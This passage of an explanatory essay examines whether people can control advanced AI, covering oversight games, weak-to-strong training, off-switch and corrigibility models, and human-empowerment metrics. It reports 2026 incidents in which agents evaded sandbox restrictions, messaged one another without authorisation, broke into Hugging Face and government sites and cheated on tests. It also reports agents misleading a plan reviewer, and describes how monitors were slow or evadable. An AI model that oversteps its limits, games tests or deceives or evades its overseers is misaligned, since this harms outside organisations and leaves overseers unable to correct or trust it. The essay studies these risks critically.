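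It would also require scientific progress. The programmers of seL4 wrote every line with the proof in mind. Developers train today's most capable AI models instead of writing them, and the models' behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose individually. An engineer might be able to prove that the software around such a model never lets it send a payment, but nobody knows how to prove that the model will never persuade a person to send one.

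The subtitle of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for people to "close the gates" to superintelligence. The essay's website suggests instead combining several AI and conventional programs into a system whose workings people can monitor. Some parts might be too complex to understand, but none would come close to human-level general intelligence by itself. Only the combination would be both general and highly capable. This would give people more places to inspect and interrupt the work. It is less clear whether the system would stay controllable as it became more capable, because it could do things that none of its parts could do alone.

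### Is there a choice between control and safety?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, thinks that even successful control would not make people safe. He illustrates four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

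The car makes more decisions at each step. At the first step, people give the orders, which may be foolish, contradictory or malicious. By the last, the AI may make better decisions, but people are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that "neither option provides control and safety". He also rejects merging people with AI, because the human part would become a bottleneck and the combined system would eventually do without it.

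His argument shows that obedience is not enough for safety, but it leaves out many ways of dividing decisions between people and machines. A car could follow the passenger's choice of destination, refuse to stop in the middle of a motorway and still let the passenger get out whenever it was safe. Societies similarly let people run their own lives but forbid them to drive through red lights. These limits take some control away from each driver but make everyone safer, and voters can change them.

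Yampolskiy would reply that this gives only partial safety, which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. He is right that small risks add up. If a system had a constant 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But with a yearly risk of 0.01%, it would be about 1%. Partial safety can therefore greatly reduce the long-term risk, even if it can't eliminate it.

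Even a guarantee that an AI is safe would apply only to that AI. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that somebody could copy an AI that engineers had proved safe, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. The original proof would still hold, but to control every superintelligence, people would also have to control who could get the software and the computers to run it, or use the safe systems to protect themselves from the others.

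### Would a smarter agent serve its employer worse?

Economists have long studied how people can delegate work to someone who knows more than they do. In a principal-agent problem, a principal, such as a business owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Bostrom described the control problem as a principal-agent problem with humanity as the principal.

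An invented example shows how the standard models work. A project earns its owner 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't. He will work hard only if doing so earns him at least 8 more on average. The owner can't see how hard he works, so she offers a bonus for success. The bonus must be at least 20, because hard work raises his chance of receiving it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of 20 is 8. With a bonus of 20, she pays 16 on average and keeps 64. If she could observe his effort, she would pay him 8 for working hard and keep 72. Economists call the extra 8 he receives when she can't observe it an agency rent.

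Now suppose she hires a more intelligent manager, who succeeds 90% of the time when he works hard and 40% of the time when he doesn't. A bonus of 16 is now enough to make him work hard. She pays 14.4 on average and keeps 75.6, and the agency rent falls to 6.4. She is better off even though the new manager is more intelligent and she still can't see what he does.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to criticise predictions that people would lose control of ever more capable AI agents. He argued that the agents in economists' models already know things their principals don't, and that the models don't imply that smarter agents do more damage. In his view, those who expect AI to be different need to explain why.

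Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that the literature provides little evidence either way, because its models depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- **The agent's advantage.** The agent usually has more information than the principal, but the models rarely include one that is much more capable in general.
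- **Enforceable contracts.** The models usually assume that both sides must keep to their agreement.
- **Pay.** The agent works because the principal pays it, whereas an AI system may have no use for wages.
- **Known options.** The principal usually knows what the agent could do, even if she can't see what it does. The feared AI takeover involves actions that nobody anticipated.

They also found the models sensitive to small changes in their assumptions, which makes it risky to apply them to an unfamiliar case.

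The invented example relies on these assumptions too. The worst the manager can do is work less hard. If he could take the whole 100 and no court could make him return it, a bonus of 20 would give him no reason to hand it over. If he could use the company's money to do something the owner had never thought of, she would not know to forbid it. Hanson is right that greater intelligence does not automatically make an agent worse for its principal. But in human societies, courts, police and rival firms limit what even the cleverest agent can get away with, and it is not clear that they could limit a superintelligence.

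Other differences could make AI easier to control than a human agent. An employer has to accept a manager's interests as they are and offer reasons to cooperate. Tobias Baumann, another of the optimists Yampolskiy quotes, points out that developers can choose an AI system's structure, its goals and its contact with the outside world. This is a large advantage if they can reliably give the system the goals they intend.

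A superintelligence might face a control problem of its own. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips and could switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI would use everything it gained to gain more, and would take the first AI's resources as well. If the first AI understood this, it would leave the second one off, just as people might decide not to activate a paperclip AI. Even an AI with an alarming goal might therefore have a reason to limit its own power. But the argument fails if the AI can become more powerful without creating a separate agent, or can ensure that its successor shares its goal.

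### What have researchers proved?

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that an impossibility theorem rules out solving a problem "as described in the claim". What such a theorem implies about controlling a superintelligence therefore depends heavily on that description. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless, but people could be safe without such a procedure. Ashby proved that a controller with few responses cannot prevent every unwanted outcome, but his proof applies only when the responses and the disturbances are related in a particular way.

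Other theorems are positive. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define shutdown instructability, a form of corrigibility, and prove that a system with this property would shut down when it should, leave people their autonomy and avoid harming its user. Their result gives engineers a definite goal but does not show that they can build a superintelligence with that property. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes corrigibility in a system able to resist it as an open research question.

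Some have argued, but not proved, that a superintelligence would outwit any controller, think too fast for meaningful oversight or escape control because of competition. *Limits to Control* (Remmelt, 2025) describes a field that aims to discover fundamental limits to controlling fully autonomous AI, along with theorems showing that long-term safety is impossible, but this impossibility is not currently an accepted result.

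In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can mean either proved impossible from stated assumptions or "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy replies to the optimists that nobody has proved control possible either, and he is right that the lack of an impossibility proof is no evidence of safety. One controllable superintelligence would refute the claim that control is impossible, but people would have to build a superintelligence to find out whether they could control it, and they might not get a second attempt if they couldn't.

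## How well has human control held as AI systems grew more capable?

In 2026, AI developers could still shut down systems that broke out of their limits, but sometimes took weeks to notice. Experiments with AI models suggest that an overseer does worse as the capability gap between it and the system it oversees widens, though these experiments used simple games.

### Overseeing a more capable system

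Researchers can't test how well people would oversee a superintelligence, so they use a weaker AI model to stand in for people and a stronger one for the superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to keep control and a "Houdini" tried to defeat it.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating at a game is G and the Houdini's is H:

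**Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))**

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. General ability does not always improve play. In a simple counting game, the weakest models all played badly, stronger models played better, and the improvement stopped once models had found the perfect strategy. A superintelligence could do no better at that game than a good short program. Oversight would be safe from even the cleverest opponent if people could turn it into a game like this, but Engels and colleagues assumed no such ceiling when they estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

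| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other villagers find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas guessing almost never wins the other three games. In all four games, the estimated success rate falls further as the gap grows.

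These estimates already assume "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a single large step works 30% of the time. Two smaller steps that each work 80% of the time would both succeed 64% of the time. Ten steps that each work 95% of the time would all succeed only 60% of the time, so adding steps eventually stops helping. In the calculations by Engels and colleagues, nesting did not help if the Houdini had the advantage even over an equally capable Guard.

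The kind of oversight also matters. In the main Debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did. More capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than its opponent does.

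Games like these are weak evidence about real oversight. The researchers told the Houdinis to be deceptive, whereas a real system might learn deception in training and practise it for months. The hidden flaws were often obvious to human readers. In Wargames, a third AI model narrated the story and decided who won, and its habits affected the play. For example, the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the games. The players were also models from early 2025 or before, much less capable than today's. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often people would lose control.

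### Can a strong model learn from a weak teacher?

People also oversee AI models by training them, partly by rating their answers. The raters will make mistakes when they don't understand an answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research on "weak-to-strong generalization" as testing whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training examples.

In the 2023 paper that introduced the term "weak-to-strong generalization", Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4, the student, on answers from a weaker teacher, a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the teacher's performance and what the student would achieve if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 90% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches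 75% has closed half the gap. With their best method, GPT-4 closed nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, it usually closed only about 10%.

The hopeful explanation is that a strong model has already learned a great deal about the task, so even a poor teacher can guide it. But Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes might be easy for a superhuman model to imitate, and that it could then learn to give the answers its teachers believe instead of the true ones. OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in 2024. Other researchers continued it, and some have since gone further by having AI systems do alignment research.

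### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, though they were supposed to work separately.

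The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some thought the test would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts such behaviour, but this is only weak support for it, because the agents came from one company and had similar training, while the thesis is about agents with almost any goal.

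OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing. They began leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. The people who dealt with a related system failure on 5 July did not realise how much it mattered. They repaired the faults they knew about and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alarms flagged the activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents reached the servers.

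Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Once OpenAI's staff understood the problem, they could still end it. They began stopping the tests on 19 July, linked them to the breach at Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. They also restricted access to the model that had done most of the damage. By then, agents had taken a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and made some private test material public. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not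 affect its customers' data.

It is harder to tell whether the agents beat good controls or weak ones. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products, and it claims in its technical report that the product safeguards would have detected the incident (OpenAI, 2026). If so, people had a suitable control and failed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or did not act on several warnings. These look more like ordinary mistakes than cases of a more intelligent system outwitting people.

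But greater capability made the mistakes more serious. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a limit, while this one often kept trying. Barriers that were enough to stop earlier models may therefore fail against more persistent ones.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong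 wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that plane crash investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for deeper inquiries into whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

### What happened after July?

OpenAI slowed its own work after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and gets rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

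OpenAI also monitored more of its models' activity. The new system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to monitor less.

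On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to work out who wrote a blog post reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system noticed after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Yet the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the "kill switch failed".

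Detection had therefore improved from weeks to minutes, but OpenAI could not stop the system as quickly as it could detect it. OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Some reviewers had seen that an agent had not found what it was looking for and assumed that it had failed to get out.

OpenAI paused training again, promising to resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon links the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions, while Mediafax links it to the September escape. In one of the summer cases, agents posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere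 on the internet. The agency said the agents had not accessed any non-public information.

OpenAI found more incidents as it reviewed its records. On 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public medicine spending got into an Australian government health portal without permission and opened some private files. Australian officials said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the case on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

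The second pause lasted 11 days. Before it ended, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown faults. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company repaired the faults and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, except for the model that had escaped in September.

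The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every such weakness in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that, according to Anthropic, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests of their hacking skills. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before the public heard of it. As at OpenAI, the models were capable enough that people's mistakes in setting up the tests harmed outsiders.

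Sometimes developers caught a problem before it reached the public. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. But a withheld model can still cause trouble from inside the company. OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

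### Are people getting better at correcting AI?

Developers also have some evidence that control is improving. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. Anthropic sells the model, so the rating would be stronger evidence if outsiders with full access had reached the same conclusion.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in other AI models. The ten faults included deception, power-seeking and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the results to improve the method.

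The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, mostly without making the models less capable. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. For each of these faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150.

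Chen and colleagues point out that the contest favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they were trying to get a lucky score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating attempts they caught and warn that agents with a stronger tendency to cheat might be harder to catch.

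In most of these experiments a strong model corrected a weak one, while people overseeing a superintelligence would be the weaker party. One smaller test reversed the roles, with Claude Sonnet 5 spending about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on a test of alignment, close to the 72% that the released version reached after Anthropic's full training. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of AI capability, so the test provides little evidence about oversight across a wide gap.

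Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the harder parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. An AI doing this research could therefore produce convincing work with a serious error, even without trying to deceive anyone. If neither people nor other AI systems noticed the error, a developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and each test of a remedy would then take days too.

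### Would control hold against a superintelligence?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, AI systems at the time could not cause this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a future loss of control was. The report came out in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even that incident was not a loss of control by the report's definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

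Better practice could prevent many failures like those of 2026. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in hacking tests happened under reduced or badly configured safeguards, and the September escape relied on a configuration error in a training environment. People at OpenAI also overlooked warnings they could have acted on. These failures therefore do not show that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Whether better practice would be enough to control a far more capable system is a separate question, and the answer also depends on that system's goals.

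The recoveries are no more reassuring, because they depended on advantages that people might not have over a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that its staff could turn off, and the damage in July was limited enough that a delay of weeks was survivable. A superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere, or do something irreversible within the 15 minutes that the September alarm took. It might also behave well until people could no longer stop it, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario. One of the investigators of the July incident wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. It could be the last if later systems are better at avoiding notice.

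It is also hard to tell from the number of incidents whether control is getting worse. The count may rise because more capable agents break their limits more often, or because developers search harder for cases, as OpenAI did after July. The record includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so a month without reports could mean that the controls worked or that nobody noticed an escape.

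## Can an AI be designed to protect human power?

In theory, designers could give an AI a reason to accept correction, or make people's power its goal. Both ideas work in simple models, but in both the AI can have less reason to accept correction as it becomes more capable. Nobody has shown that either would work in a powerful system.

OpenAI's barriers and alarms in 2026 were external controls on agents that kept looking for ways around them. A better design would change the agents' goals so that they had no reason to evade the controls.

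### Why would a machine leave its off switch alone?

A machine with almost any fixed goal has reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would keep its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. As in Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model, the robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

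Suppose the robot manages a woman's savings and is thinking of selling her shares. The sale is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. She knows whether the sale is good, but she makes the wrong choice with probability e. On average, the robot's options are worth:

**Acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)**

**Waiting for her decision: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)**

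If p is 0.6 and she never makes mistakes, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, because she would stop every bad sale. When the sale is more likely to be good than bad, waiting is the best option as long as e is below 1 − p. The robot therefore tolerates less human error as it becomes better informed:

| Robot's confidence that the sale is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she makes no mistakes | Highest error rate it tolerates |
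|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If a robot manages the savings of a user who is wrong 5% of the time, it will wait for her decision when it is 90% sure what to do, but not when it is 99% sure, even though her judgement is no worse. If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring her will make her richer on average, but she will have lost control of her savings. Greater intelligence can therefore make a machine harder to control, even if its only goal is to do what is best for its user.

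In the table, a bad sale costs as much as a good one earns. If a bad sale would cost her 1,000 instead of 10, a robot that was 99% sure would expect a small loss from acting, and would wait for her even if she made the wrong choice almost half the time. A machine that accounts for rare disasters would therefore keep consulting people about dangerous actions after it had stopped asking about harmless ones. People may also make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

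Sometimes a machine should not defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might judge that adults understand its plans no better than a toddler understands driving.

Designers cannot solve this by keeping the machine permanently unsure what people want, because it would be of little use. In the model, uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from, so the incentive to defer may be hardest to preserve in the most versatile machines.

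The robot in the model also learns about the woman's wishes only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself.

She may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this with a version of the game in which the players see only part of the situation. Suppose the robot has read the company's accounts and knows that selling is wise, but everything she knows suggests that it is probably a mistake. She would sensibly stop the sale, so the robot has reason not to ask her. It could show her the accounts instead, but that would help only if she could understand them.

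### Making a machine indifferent

Another approach changes the machine's rewards rather than its beliefs. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a correctable machine should tolerate, and preferably help, people's attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure broke, the machine should repair it or at least report it. Any new systems it built should be correctable too.

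A method called utility indifference compensates a machine for the reward it loses when it is shut down. Suppose a cleaning robot expects 100 points for finishing a building and nothing if someone presses its off button. It has reason to guard the button. If it received 120 points for being shut down, it would have reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If it received exactly 100, it would gain nothing by influencing the decision either way.

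But a robot that is indifferent to being shut down may not keep shutdown possible. Carey and Everitt explain that it plans as if the order will never come, so it has no reason to maintain a part that it needs only for shutting down, and it might build helper robots that ignore the button. A later version, causal indifference, makes the robot prepare for both being shut down and continuing to run, while disregarding its own influence on which one occurs. This addresses the problem with helper robots, but still gives the robot no reason to tell people what they need to know to make the right decision.

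### What would keep people in charge?

Carey and Everitt proved that one form of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, would protect users. They define it by three conditions and illustrate the problem with a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible.

The chatbot must be obedient, meaning that it stops when the user asks and does not continue in a new window. This requirement covers everything between the order and the shutdown, including any other systems the chatbot has put to work. If the kill switch fails, the system does not meet the requirement, even if the AI itself would have complied.

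The user must also be vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever, judging by what she can observe, continuing would be worse for her than stopping. A chatbot that threatened her or hid what it was doing could obey every order and still keep control, because she would never order it to shut down.

Finally, the chatbot must be cautious, so that turning it off would not harm her. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by becoming her only way to reach a doctor.

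An alternative is a machine that works out for itself when it should stop. It would need less supervision, and Carey and Everitt prove that it would also benefit its user if it was cautious. In one of their cases, a chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but it understands her so well that it always stops at the right time. If she changed her mind and simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would fail her. They also prove that only an obedient machine with a vigilant user is guaranteed not to obstruct her however her wishes change, provided that the change does not make her less vigilant. Satisfying people's present wishes is therefore not enough to protect their power to choose new goals.

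The conditions are hard to meet, partly because vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the user. Checking them perfectly would require knowing her values, which would make her instructions almost unnecessary. None of the earlier methods that Carey and Everitt examined guarantees all three conditions without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm does, but only if the machine can interpret the conditions correctly and meet them. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects.

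Even a machine that met all three conditions could manipulate people. In another example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. The user is still better off letting it continue, so even a vigilant user would not turn it off. Shutdown is also hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, because ideally the system would hand control back to people before it stopped.

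### Counting what people can do

A machine that people can correct may leave them no more powerful than before. Some researchers have therefore tried to make human power the machine's goal, which requires a way to measure that power.

Many of them start from formal empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

**Formal empowerment = max I(A; S′)**

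Here A is the person's action and S′ is a later state of the world. The mutual information, I, is the number of bits an observer would learn about the state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

If each action has one certain result, a person's formal empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair can reach five rooms, which gives her log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If a robot opens a door to five more rooms, she has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit. If she ended up in a random room whatever she did, she would have zero bits, because her actions would make no difference. The robot can increase her formal empowerment without knowing which room she wants to visit.

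In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed formal empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Their robot would instead maintain a person's empowerment, that person's influence over the robot and the robot's own empowerment.

Formal empowerment is hard to compute, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) note in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Because of this difficulty, Yuqing Du and colleagues had used a simpler measure in 2020, based on how widely the final states varied if the person acted at random.

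Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is encouraging because it left more of the choices to the programmer than an assistant that tries to finish everything. But the study was small, and the participants' preference is weak evidence that the assistant gave them more power.

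Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. A robot could clear boxes from a woman's hallway by stacking them in front of her neighbour's door. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in simple simulated worlds and found that an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment could greatly reduce a bystander's influence. Maximising both people's empowerment reduced the harm but made the assistant less useful to its user.

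### Counting goals instead of states

Formal empowerment ignores what people might want, and assumes that they make perfect use of their options. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that tries to correct both faults. The robot starts from a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, it estimates the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for habits, mistakes and what she expects other people to do. It then calculates:

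**Power = log₂ Σ V(g)²**

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, can give each result at most a 50% chance, so they have log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The robot in the off-switch game tries to guess what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham tested whether a robot could be useful without doing this, if it was rewarded only for increasing a person's power. In a small simulated grid, a locked door separated a simulated human from the square she was trying to reach, and the robot did not know her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

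The test shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but in a very easy case. There was one human, her possible goals were the squares on a map, and opening the door could not hurt anybody. Real people's goals are much harder to list, and a robot would have to predict how people would behave while pursuing each goal.

The measure is also supposed to stop the robot from overwhelming people with choices. In the basic model, a person is exp(β) times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one, and the measure is highest when she has about exp(β) − 1 options. If exp(β) is 20, that is 19 options, but she would then get what she wanted only about 53% of the time, compared with 83% if she had five. The measure is higher for 19 options than for five, though many people would prefer five.

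### From one person to everyone

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) extends the idea to whole populations. The robot calculates each person's power from their chances of achieving different goals. It combines everyone's power into a total for each moment, then combines those totals over time and across possible futures.

They do not simply add up people's power, because a robot could then take the last choices from a few people if others gained more. If person h has power Iₕ, the total at any moment is:

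**P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ)**

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people can each choose between two certain outcomes, which gives each of them 1 bit of power. The total is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the robot removes the first person's choice, her term in the sum rises from ½ to 1, so the total falls below 0 however many options the second person gains.

This protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people, the robot could increase the total by taking away the first person's choice if the other two each went from two options to eight. ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last choice against any gain to a million others, and about 33 to protect it against any gain to everyone else on Earth. But with such a large ξ, the total depends almost entirely on the people with the least power. The robot might make enormous efforts to give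 one of them a slightly better option while ignoring large gains for everyone else.

The objective also discourages the robot from sacrificing human power at one time for human power at another, and from taking risks with it. Heitzig and Potham derive these features from explicit principles, so critics can see which principles they would have to reject. But the 2026 paper is theoretical, and the grid experiment had only one human, so the experiment did not test whether a robot would share power fairly among people.

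### Unwanted side effects

Some of the predicted behaviour is what people would want from an assistant. The robot would commit to responding to orders in particular ways, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one simple case, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it would check once before acting.

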